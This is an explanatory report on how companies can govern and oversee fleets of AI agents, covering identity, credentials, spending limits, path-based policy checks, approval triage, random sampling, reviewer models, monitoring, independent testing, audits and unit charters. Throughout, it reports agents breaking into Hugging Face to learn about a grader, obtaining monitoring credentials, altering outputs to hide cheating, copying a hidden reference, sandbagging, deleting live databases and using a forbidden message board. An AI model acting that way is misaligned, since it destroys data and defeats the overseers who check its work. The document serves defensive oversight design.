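*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* would add a hash, a short code computed from the agent's instructions and tools, to each entry. The control system recomputes the hash when a task starts and refuses to run the agent if it has changed. This stops anyone from quietly giving a registered agent new tools. But every edit to the instructions also requires a new registration, which would annoy a team that revises them 20 times a day unless software handles the registration too.

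Each agent also needs its own account. If the refund agent uses an engineer's login, the log doesn't make clear which of them acted, and the company can't switch off the agent without locking out the engineer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. A log entry can then show that the refund agent acted and which engineer it was working for. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also treats every agent as a distinct identity.

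Most of the delay from giving an agent a separate identity comes from setting it up, and there is almost none after that. The quickest way to start an agent is to run it on a developer's own computer, under the developer's own account, and NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer this. A company that wants them to stop has to make it about as quick to start an agent under its own identity.

### Credentials that expire

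Many agents hold an API key, a fixed password for a piece of software. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, often gives broad access, and tends to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. The alternative is a token that works for one task and then expires. The refund agent might get a token that lets it read Norwegian orders for 30 minutes, so anyone who found the token in a log the next day couldn't use it.

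Expiring credentials prevent the kind of leftover access that the intruders who broke into Microsoft found in an old test application. A program can issue a token in well under a second, so the delay is small unless a person has to approve each request. Long tasks are more inconvenient because a token may expire partway through, and the agent then has to request another.

A short lifetime is much less useful against the agent that holds the token. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after 15 minutes would still have allowed it. For agents, what a token permits matters more than how long it lasts. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find and use an orphaned credential, so limiting new tokens isn't enough if the company leaves old ones active.

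### Live systems and backups

Replit separated its test and live systems after its agent deleted a customer's database. To keep the two separate, an agent working on a test should have no credential for the live system and no network connection to it.

This takes more time than using separate identities. Somebody has to keep the copy similar to the real system, and some faults appear only with real customers and real data. An agent investigating one of those faults has to wait for a person or a different agent with live access. For the web shop, that might make a ten-minute repair take an hour, which is acceptable for most faults but painful when customers can't pay.

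Backups are the last protection when an agent does delete live data. They belong in an account that no agent has credentials for, with a lock that prevents anyone from deleting a copy for, say, 30 days. This doesn't slow the agents, but the company pays for storage and for regular tests of whether it can restore the data. It can still lose whatever arrived after the last copy, so a shop that takes 200 orders an hour and backs up its data every six hours could lose up to 1,200 orders.

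The same backups protect against other people's agents. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a June 2026 extortion attack in which an attacker's agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals.

### Limits on money and speed

A spending limit stops an agent stuck in a loop from running up a large bill, and a rate limit restricts how much an agent can do before someone notices a mistake. Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong people at midnight, €40 at a time, and nobody looks until eight in the morning. At one payment a second, the shop loses about €1.15 million, but a limit of 50 payments an hour would reduce the loss to €16,000.

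*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends enforcing limits on agents' actions at the gateway through which agents reach other systems. Limits written into an agent's instructions are weaker because the agent may not follow them. Limits also have to cover the whole fleet, because 100 refund agents that may each make 50 payments an hour can together make 5,000.

Limits don't slow an agent's work on a normal day, but they can on an unusual one. If the shop really does owe 3,000 customers a refund, its agent would need two and a half days to issue them at 50 an hour. Somebody outside the team should be able to raise the limit quickly, with an end date so that the increase doesn't become permanent.

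### Records the team can't edit

The gateway can also keep the audit trail by copying each request and result to a store that neither the agents nor their team can change. Otherwise, an agent or employee who causes damage can also delete the evidence, and OpenAI's agents have obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

Complete logs can expose sensitive data, which is a bigger problem than the milliseconds it takes to write each entry. A complete record of an agent that handles payroll, for example, contains the payroll. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests splitting the log in two. Auditors could routinely see which agent did what and when, while access to the contents would be more restricted and reserved for investigating incidents.

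No log can fully explain why an agent acted. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how agents can record their intent, as well as their actions, in a way that others can verify.

### Two permitted steps that break a rule

One reader commented under NIST's blog post that a company can know every agent's identity, and have validly authorised every action, and still lose track of whether the work as a whole is what anyone agreed to. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives a formal account of this problem. It proposes that a control system check each step before the agent takes it, using a policy function for each rule j:

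π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its register entry. P_i is the path of i steps completed so far, with their inputs and outputs, and s\* is the proposed next step. Σ is the fleet's shared record of facts such as which agents have handled which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the step would break the rule.

Ordinary access control ignores P_i and Σ. It gives 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't.

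Suppose the web shop has a finance agent that forecasts salary costs and answers suppliers' questions about invoices. It may read payroll and email suppliers. The company adds a rule that an agent may not email a supplier after reading payroll, because salaries might end up in the email. A second agent, which deals only with suppliers, has no access to payroll but can read files that the finance agent saves in a shared folder.

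| Agent | Steps so far | Proposed step | Access control | Rule using the path alone | Rule using the path and Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent | None | Read payroll | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance agent | Read an invoice | Email a supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance agent | Read payroll | Email a supplier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier agent | Read the finance agent's summary of payroll | Email a supplier | 0 | 0 | 1 |

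Access control permits all four steps, since each agent has permission for each action it takes. A rule based on an agent's path stops the finance agent from emailing a supplier after reading payroll, but it doesn't stop the two agents from leaking the salaries together, because the supplier agent has never opened payroll. To catch this, the control system has to mark the summary as payroll data when the finance agent saves it, store the mark in Σ, and apply it to any agent that opens the file.

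*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests that agents should pass along marks like these when they delegate work to one another, but it leaves the details as an open problem. Maurits Kaptein and Vassilis-Javed Khan, who wrote the paper with one other person, work at Kyvvu, which is developing a control system of this kind. In Kyvvu's version, updates to Σ take a moment to spread, and the paper acknowledges that the system may miss violations when many agents run at once. It calls these edge cases, but they would occur constantly in a fleet of thousands of agents.

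The payroll rule is also crude because it would block harmless emails. An agent that had opened payroll to count the staff couldn't email a supplier about printer paper in the same task. It could send that email in a separate task that starts without the payroll data in its context, which would take a few extra seconds.

### From scores to decisions

The control system combines the scores from all its rules into one, the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

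v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

It then allows the step, pauses the task so a person can look or the agent can try something else, or blocks the step and ends the task.

With many rules, the formula can block harmless steps. If 20 rules each give a harmless step a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the system may block a step that no single rule would have stopped. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so if two rules cover the same risk, it counts that risk twice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see what they would have blocked.

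The scores aren't real probabilities yet, either. One of the paper's example rules rates data by sensitivity and divides by the top of the scale, so an agent that has read data rated 4 out of 5 gets a score of 0.8 when it tries to send anything outside the company. Nobody has shown that 80% of such attempts would be violations. Finding out would require a set of past tasks in which people had judged what was and wasn't a violation, and the paper says no large enough set exists.

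The paper contains no experiments and leaves measuring the delay from its checks to future work. It predicts that this delay will be small compared with the time a model takes to choose its next step, which is plausible because most rules need only a few stored facts.

It also assumes that agents don't plan around the control system, and describes this as reasonable for the agents of March 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn more about a scoring program that they expected to check their work. Rules about paths should still catch accidents, which probably make up most of the problems in an ordinary company, but they are much less dependable against an agent that is trying to avoid them.

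### A fixed list of actions

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a stricter design on working business software. The agent can act on the company's systems only by filling in a request from a fixed list of typed action contracts, so it can't write its own commands. Each contract specifies what information a request must contain, who may make it, how to check it and which existing software function carries it out.

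To create a customer record, for example, the agent fills in the same fields as an employee, and the software applies the same checks. The software shows the agent only the actions that its current user may take. If the agent asks to update a customer and several match the name, the software returns the matches and changes nothing until someone picks one.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure. With the contracts and their checks in force, the system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. With three of the safety layers switched off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice. Both times, the user had permission to make the change and the request was valid, so the software's ordinary checks did not block it.

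The checks seem to have made the agent more useful as well as safer. When a request failed with a precise message about a missing field, the agent could correct the request. Without those messages, it retried blindly or falsely reported success.

This is better evidence than most proposals in the field have, but it is still thin. If the safety layers made no difference to how many tasks the system completed, a gap as large as 23 against 17 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, assuming the two sets of trials are independent. Finding no unsafe actions in 25 trials is also compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that some of the protections don't depend on such statistics, because the program blocks a forbidden action whatever the model requests. That is right as long as the program has no bugs. They also report that the AI was 13 to 18 times as fast as working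 by hand, but they estimated the manual times from industry figures.

A fixed list suits work like refunds and customer records, where a company can write down every action in advance. It suits programming much less well, because most of a coding agent's usefulness comes from running commands that nobody listed. Contracts alone don't solve the payroll problem either, since reading payroll and emailing a supplier could each be a valid request. A company could use contracts to limit the steps and path rules to limit their order.

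### The CASE framework

Telukunta and colleagues argue that companies need different methods for single agents, groups of interacting agents, the people who supervise them and the fleet as a whole. They borrow from control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations, which they abbreviate as CASE. They list more than 20 controls, including most of those above, and name the failure each is meant to prevent.

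The framework's most distinctive part deals with errors that spread through a group of agents. Let k be the average number of further errors that one agent's error causes in others. If k is 0.8, one error leads to about five in total, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, and then the spread stops. If k is above 1, errors can keep multiplying. A company can lower k by dividing its fleet into cells that share no files or budgets, and by labelling shared files with their origin, which is also needed in the supplier agent's case. But agents in different cells can't easily build on each other's work.

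Testing agents one at a time won't reveal k, and the number of pairs that might affect each other grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 499,500 with 1,000.

Telukunta and colleagues also want a fleet's autonomy to depend on its error rate. A company sets a target, such as 99.9% correct decisions, which allows ten errors in 10,000. The fleet may do more on its own while its errors stay well below that limit, and less as they approach it. The rule is attractive for an exempt team, provided someone outside the team counts the errors.

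None of this has been tested in a trial. Telukunta and colleagues say they have operated the controls in a very large company, but they publish no results from it. Their three studies classify public records of 62 incidents, 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments. They find that no tool fully covers the interactions between agents and that all 35 deployments fall into the lowest of their maturity levels. The second result partly reflects the method, because a company that published nothing about a control scored zero for it, and a zero in one area was enough to keep a company at the lowest level.

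Their incident study suggests that a company should get basic controls such as narrow permissions working before it worries about k, which may be more useful than the point they emphasise. They assigned each incident to the earliest of the four levels at which a working control could have interrupted it, and for 52 of the 62 that was the single agent. AI models did most of the classifying, and the classifications from two models made by different companies matched only moderately well before one of the researchers resolved the differences.

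### How far have companies got?

O'Reilly's article collects several surveys from 2026, all sponsored by companies that sell software for managing identities or access. These companies benefit when customers believe current practice is poor.

| Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|
| CyberArk | 1% of 500 US security practitioners had fully introduced privileged access that is granted only when needed; 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on |
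| Delinea | 74% of organisations said agents and other software accounts need standing access to keep services running; 59% said they had no workable alternative |
| Netwrix | 76% of organisations did not fully govern or monitor software accounts, including agents |
| Saviynt | 75% of security chiefs had found unapproved AI tools running in live systems |

The words "fully" and "at least half" make the results look worse than other wording might. Delinea also found that 16% of organisations used access granted only when needed, while 34% used long-lived credentials. The 16% is poor, but well above CyberArk's 1%. Even so, the surveys show that standing access is normal, and an agent that starts work in such a company will probably inherit some of it.

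Delinea's 74% figure suggests that many companies keep standing access on purpose. They worry that if the system that issues temporary credentials fails overnight, everything that depends on it will stop. A company can test this fear by moving a few unimportant agents to expiring credentials and counting the interruptions over a month.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies that want an official standard for agent identity will have to wait. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses but still describes the project as planned. The project would build working examples with commercial software, possibly for office work, security and programming, and produce a practical guide. It would initially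 leave out agents from outside the company, such as a supplier's agent that negotiates with the web shop's agent.

The NIST centre running the project has released a summary of the responses and is still taking comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses instead of "AI". In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting people's and agents' access tokens from theft and misuse. The series of blog posts continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

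In the meantime, NIST advises using existing standards. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets a program act for a person with limited permission. SPIFFE, a newer standard, gives each running program an identity that others can verify. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to its rightful holder, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. A company could adopt all three now, and the eventual guide will probably build on them, since NIST lists OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards it is considering.

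### The most valuable target

If one control system manages every agent's permissions, an intruder who captures it can approve any action by any agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges this risk and adds that if the system breaks down, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run without checks. The paper recommends stopping them. With a control system that works 99.9% of the time, the fleet would be idle for about nine hours a year, which most companies could tolerate. Backup copies of the system would reduce that downtime, but the company would have to protect each copy as well.

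A central system for managing access gives attackers a single target, but the case for it is persuasive at a company that leaves keys in configuration files and logs. Such a company already has hundreds of small, unguarded targets, and a single system with its own security staff is easier to defend. The case is weaker at a company whose departments already manage their own access well, because a central system would connect risks that are now separate.

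A better reply is to make sure the central system is never the only check. In Sohail and Haider's design, a request that passes the control layer still has to pass the business software's own checks. When they switched off parts of the control layer, those checks caught most of the violations, though not the two changes to the wrong record. An intruder who captured the control layer would therefore gain less than the objection implies. A company can also separate the system that evaluates requests from the one that issues credentials. An intruder who captured the first could approve requests but wouldn't have the payroll credentials.

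NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to test and secure the monitors themselves. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but an ordinary company's exempt team may need the advice just as much. If the team's agents can propose changes to any of the company's code, they can propose changes to the system that limits them, and a team that has dropped human review could merge such a change without anyone noticing. The control system's code and rules should therefore be kept out of the fleet's reach and managed by people who don't report to the team.

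## How can people check work that agents do faster than anyone can read?

A fleet with narrow permissions can still do a lot of damage. An agent allowed to pay refunds can pay the wrong people, and one allowed to edit code can break the shop. Traditionally, a person approves risky actions first, but a fleet can send requests faster than anyone can consider them.

Suppose 200 agents each take 30 actions an hour, or 6,000 altogether. If 2% of those actions need approval, 120 requests arrive every hour. At three minutes each, they take six hours to review, so six people must review requests constantly. If the fleet runs day and night, the company needs about 25 full-time staff to keep six on duty. Even that is slightly too few, because requests come in bursts and reviewers who are always busy can't clear a backlog.

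Telukunta and colleagues adapt a condition for oversight from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. The range of situations that people can handle, multiplied by how much their tools extend it, must at least equal the range of things the agents might do at their busiest. Otherwise, they argue, oversight is only ceremonial. Counting requests is a crude way to measure that range, but it gives an idea of the gap. One reviewer clears 20 requests an hour, so a company with a single reviewer and 120 requests an hour needs either tools that make that person six times as productive or far fewer requests.

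### Approving only what is hard to undo

The easiest way to reduce requests is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. The table divides the same 120 requests, again with invented numbers.

| Type of action | Requests per hour | What happens | Human time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little harm (editing a help page) | 80 | A person checks 1 in 20 afterwards | 12 minutes |
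| Easy to undo, serious harm (changing the checkout page) | 24 | A person checks 1 in 4 soon afterwards | 18 minutes |
| Hard to undo, little harm (emailing one customer) | 12 | A second model reviews each one first and passes 1 in 4 to a person | 9 minutes |
| Hard to undo, serious harm (deleting live data) | 4 | A person approves each one, taking ten minutes | 40 minutes |

The total falls from 360 minutes to 79, so two people can do the work comfortably. The most dangerous actions also get more than three times as much attention as before.

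The sorting has to be based on totals as well as single actions, since 100 refunds of €40 cost as much as one of €4,000. A deletion should count as easy to undo only if somebody has recently tested the backup. Someone outside the team should do the sorting, because the team saves time whenever it labels an action harmless.

The evidence for this approach comes from cases rather than trials. The deletions at PocketOS and Amazon Web Services both went ahead without a second person's approval, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. An approver might not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, though, because a busy engineer who read that it affected only the staging environment, and didn't know what the token allowed, might well have approved it.

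### Rubber-stamping and alert fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The best research on this comes from medicine and laboratory experiments, so it applies to agent fleets only by analogy.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on how doctors respond to computer warnings about prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those overrides were justified because the warning didn't matter for that patient. Similarly, we can't tell from a 98% approval rate alone whether a manager is rubber-stamping an agent's requests or the agent is very reliable.

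In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Workload by itself made no clear difference, and clinicians did not gradually start ignoring a new alert. The study was observational, but it suggests that a company should first remove repeated requests, such as an agent asking 40 times a day whether it may run the same tests.

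Another problem is that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a target among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the targets when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of these misses disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, but in later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, many remained.

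Harmful requests should be rare in a well-run fleet, which makes it hard for approvers to stay alert for them. Airports address the same problem by projecting fake weapons onto screeners' displays. A company could similarly plant some harmful requests among the real ones and have software block any planted request that someone approves. This would keep approvers alert and show how many harmful requests they miss.

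### Random checks

Checking a random sample after the event doesn't hold up the fleet. If a share p of all actions break a rule, the chance that n random checks catch at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of actions are violations, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of catching at least one. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 checks, or 150 hours of work at three minutes each. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, which makes sampling attractive for large fleets. But at that violation rate, the invented fleet commits about 48 violations in an eight-hour day. At 300 checks a day, reaching a 95% chance of finding the first violation would take ten days, and the fleet would commit about 480 in that time.

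The formula also applies only if each check is a separate random draw. Reviewers usually have to read a whole task to understand one action in it, and violations often cluster within a task. Suppose each task has 30 actions, and one task in 300 contains nine violations and the rest contain none. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but a reviewer who reads ten whole tasks, again 300 actions, has only about a 3% chance of reading the one with violations.

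Hidden violations are even harder to find. If a reviewer recognises only one in ten of the violations in the sample, p effectively falls to a tenth of its value, and a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 30,000 checks. A violation may consist of steps that each look acceptable, as in the payroll example, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same problem with a model built for long tasks. Agents may also try to hide what they did. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating, though none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its monitors use.

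A company can find many more violations with the same number of checks by concentrating on risky actions. Suppose a risk score places half of all violations in the riskiest 1% of actions, and 5% of the actions in that group are violations. Checking 59 of them at random then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Some checks should still be drawn at random from all actions, or reviewers will find only the kinds of violation that the score was designed to detect.

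### Tests the agents can't see

A test can check thousands of results without anyone reading them, but agents may learn to satisfy a test they can see. StrongDM hides its test scenarios from its coding agents for this reason.

Hiding the test helps only if the agents can't reach it. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original and copied it exactly. The training process rewarded this, which made similar cheating more likely. Tests and reference answers therefore belong on systems that the fleet has no credentials for.

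An agent that can't see the test may still realize it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this among the limits of fixed tests, which OpenAI supplements with monitoring and adversarial audits. An ordinary company can reduce the problem by drawing its tests from past work, so they look like the agent's usual tasks.

### A second model as reviewer

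AI models can read as fast as agents write, but some of the best recent evidence on how well they review comes from *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Several models were asked to find the misbehaviour in a set of agent transcripts that people had already labelled for METR. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability).

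These are good results, but when misbehaviour is rare, a 5% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of a fleet's 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The reviewer model would catch eight of them and also flag about 500 innocent transcripts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Reading those 508 flagged transcripts would still be far better than reading 508 at random, which would find about half a case on average.

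Hall and Thompson conclude that models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the ones they could test aren't suitable where a company must catch almost every case. The estimate needs a simple correction. If the model flags a share f of all transcripts, the true rate is about:

(f − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

If the monitor flags 6.5% of transcripts, about 2% of all transcripts contain sandbagging. This correction works poorly for very rare behaviour. If the real false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would change by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate of a violation that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts.

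The sandbagging in the test was also mostly artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task, then removed those instructions from its reasoning. Agents that sandbag without being told to may be harder to spot.

A company could require two models to agree before alerting a person. If their mistakes were independent, the 500 false alarms would fall to 25, while the real cases caught would drop only from eight to about six. But models that share a base model may make the same mistakes, a problem Telukunta and colleagues cite as "monoculture risk". Using a second model from a different developer should help, though nobody knows by how much.

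METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts, or roughly $300 each. The investigators warned that their AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That's a serious flaw in an auditor, since an agent that breaks a rule has usually written down an argument that the rule doesn't apply. Some models may also refuse to do the review. Hall and Thompson could not test Fable 5 or Opus 5 because both declined to label the logs.

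A reviewer model can also check actions before they happen. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. This is encouraging, but the experiments used runs that OpenAI already knew had gone badly, so they can't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

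### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

Unlike sampling, automated monitoring is supposed to check everything. OpenAI has published the most detail on how to do this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that use little compute to examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response.

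The cheap first stage makes monitoring affordable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot. For a fleet whose models cost $50,000 a month to run, that would be about $10,000 a month, much less than the pay of six full-time approvers.

The system should also send people very few alerts. Over about five months, an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, but that is a fairly easy standard because employees mostly report what is obvious.

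Reading the agents' reasoning helps because models often write down what they intend to do. OpenAI reports that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders. But in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when they trained a model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A team that penalises its agents for what a monitor reads in their reasoning may therefore stop them from writing about misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour itself.

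Monitoring is also too slow to prevent some kinds of damage. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detects something concerning. For the most serious kind of alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, staff began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert, so this rule could have saved about five hours. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Actions that quick and destructive need approval beforehand.

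OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the July breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had already studied the attack in detail and improved its ability to recognise the same kinds of behaviour. The next attack would be harder to catch, since it may look quite different.

### Testers who don't report to the unit

In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that METR's outside review had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two reviewers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had three weeks, access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. They reviewed the system as it stood on July 21, so their findings don't contradict OpenAI's estimate about the monitoring it introduced later.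 The review shows that outsiders with good access can find problems that a capable, well-funded company has not yet fixed.

The people who build a monitor tend to test it against failures they have already thought of, and they also decide how much its misses matter. After its long-running model misbehaved during internal use in 2026, OpenAI replayed some of the cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out and did no harm. An independent tester might have graded the command by the harm it could have done, which would be a better guide to what a similar command might do next time.

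An exempt unit has even more reason to grade itself generously, because it could lose its exemption after a bad result. The testers should report to someone outside the unit, choose their own samples, and have nothing to gain from the fleet's success. Most companies can't bring in METR, but internal auditors could run the tests with help from engineers in another department.

Outsiders take time to learn the system, and the team probably knows its weak points better than anyone. The team should therefore keep running its own tests and use the independent ones to supplement them.

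OpenAI is now trying a more permanent arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules rightly cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Publication is particularly important because an assessor who can't publish has little influence over a company that ignores the findings. OpenAI still chooses the assessors, so they still depend on it for access.

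### How to audit a fleet

Stanford Law School's essay on StrongDM points out that no established method exists for auditing software that agents build and test. A company can still combine older methods into a reasonable audit.

The auditor first needs to check that the records are complete, for example by comparing the fleet's logs with the bills from its AI supplier. If the company paid for 10 billion tokens and the logs account for only 8 billion, a fifth of the work wasn't logged. The auditor should also check how much of the fleet's work is monitored. When OpenAI wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to its long-running model, it was describing monitored internal use. Its unmonitored evaluation agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before.

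Next, the auditor can use software to check whether every serious, irreversible action had a valid approval, and how many seconds the approver spent on it. People then read a random sample of whole tasks and a larger share of the risky ones. Alerts that staff closed without acting, such as OpenAI's from June 27, deserve special attention.

Complaints and corrections can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses. An auditor of the web shop could look for customers who wrote back about a refund, or for changes that an engineer reversed within a day.

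The auditor also replays past incidents in an isolated copy of the system, with the current safeguards switched on. Agents don't behave the same way every time, and OpenAI notes that its own replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. A single clean replay is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and even 20 clean replays are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The auditor should include some incidents that the monitor's builders have never seen, and should also plant new kinds of violations.

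The company should set the pass marks before the audit starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The pass marks below are only examples.

| What the auditor checks | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Logs against AI bills | The logs account for at least 99% of usage |
| All serious, irreversible actions | Each had a valid approval beforehand |
| 3,000 random actions | No violations |
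| 59 planted violations | The monitors catch all of them |
| Past incidents, each replayed 20 times | No replay leads to serious harm |
| Alerts closed without action | An independent reviewer agrees with the reasons |

Catching all 59 planted violations would give the company 95% confidence that its monitors catch at least 95% of violations like those. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions include no violations, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But the invented fleet takes about three million actions in a quarter's ordinary working days, so it could pass this check and still have committed about 3,000 violations. A company might tolerate that many badly worded emails but not that many wrong payments, so it needs to check every serious action.

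The audit should also cover managers' decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an investigation focused on the models' behaviour can end up giving the company its defence. An auditor who finds that an agent misused a credential should also ask who issued it, who knew how much access it gave and who decided to delay monitoring.

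A passing result also goes out of date quickly. Telukunta and colleagues cite an argument that an audit at a single point in time can't be the only oversight of agents that choose their own steps. A new model or tool can suddenly change a fleet's behaviour, so a company should repeat the replays and planted violations after each major change and continue the random checks in between.

OpenAI would put more of the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. An exempt unit could write a shorter version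 for its fleet, stating what could go wrong, which safeguard should prevent it and what evidence shows that the safeguard works. The auditor could then try to disprove it.

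## Who should answer for the unit, and who can stop it?

An auditor can show that a fleet's monitors miss violations, but someone with authority has to act on the finding. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using a forbidden message board and advised that the run could continue. A company is less likely to improvise such a decision if it has written down which executive answers for the unit and who may stop its agents.

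### A charter for six people and 300 agents

StrongDM's AI team wrote its charter in an hour. A charter that also protects the rest of the company takes longer to agree on but can still fit on half a page. Suppose the web shop sets up a unit of six people and 300 agents to repair its delivery and refund software.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and repair faults in the delivery and refund software. Other work needs a new charter. |
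| Controls waived | (a) Human review of code changes that the unit can reverse within ten minutes. (b) The weekly change meeting. |
| Replacements | For (a): hidden tests, a reviewer model from a second developer, and engineers from another department who read 50 random changes a month. For (b): a daily list of changes for customer support. |
| Out of bounds | Payroll, customer passwords, backups, audit logs and the system that sets agents' permissions. |
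| Spending limit | €20,000 a month for AI models, and €2,000 a day in refunds by all agents together. |
| Accountable executive | The chief operating officer. |
| Stopping | Anyone in the unit, security or customer support may pause the agents. A restart needs both the chief operating officer and the head of security. |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, unless the risk committee renews the charter in writing. |
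| Return to ordinary rules | At once, if an agent enters a system that is out of bounds, if more than an hour of logs is missing, or if the outside engineers would have blocked more than two of a month's 50 changes. |

The purpose clause limits the exemption to the work it describes. Without it, a unit allowed to change delivery rates without review could use the same exemption to rebuild the checkout. The charter also waives only the controls it names, so whoever draws up a refund list still can't release the money.

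Pairing each waived control with a replacement makes someone work out what the control was for. Perhaps a weekly meeting's only use was to warn customer support about changes, and a daily list of changes would do that better. If nobody can think of a replacement, the executive should keep the control or accept the risk in writing.

Like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, the list of systems out of bounds is only a promise until the agents' credentials match it.

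One executive, the chief operating officer, answers for the unit, because two might each assume that the other is watching it. Sponsors tend to become protective of their projects, as the A-12's program office did, so the chief operating officer can't restart the agents alone.

An exemption with no end date is much like standing access. If the exemption has an end date, the unit has to argue for renewal, and the ordinary rules return if nobody acts. OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, and the company's risk committee could ask about all three before renewing the exemption.

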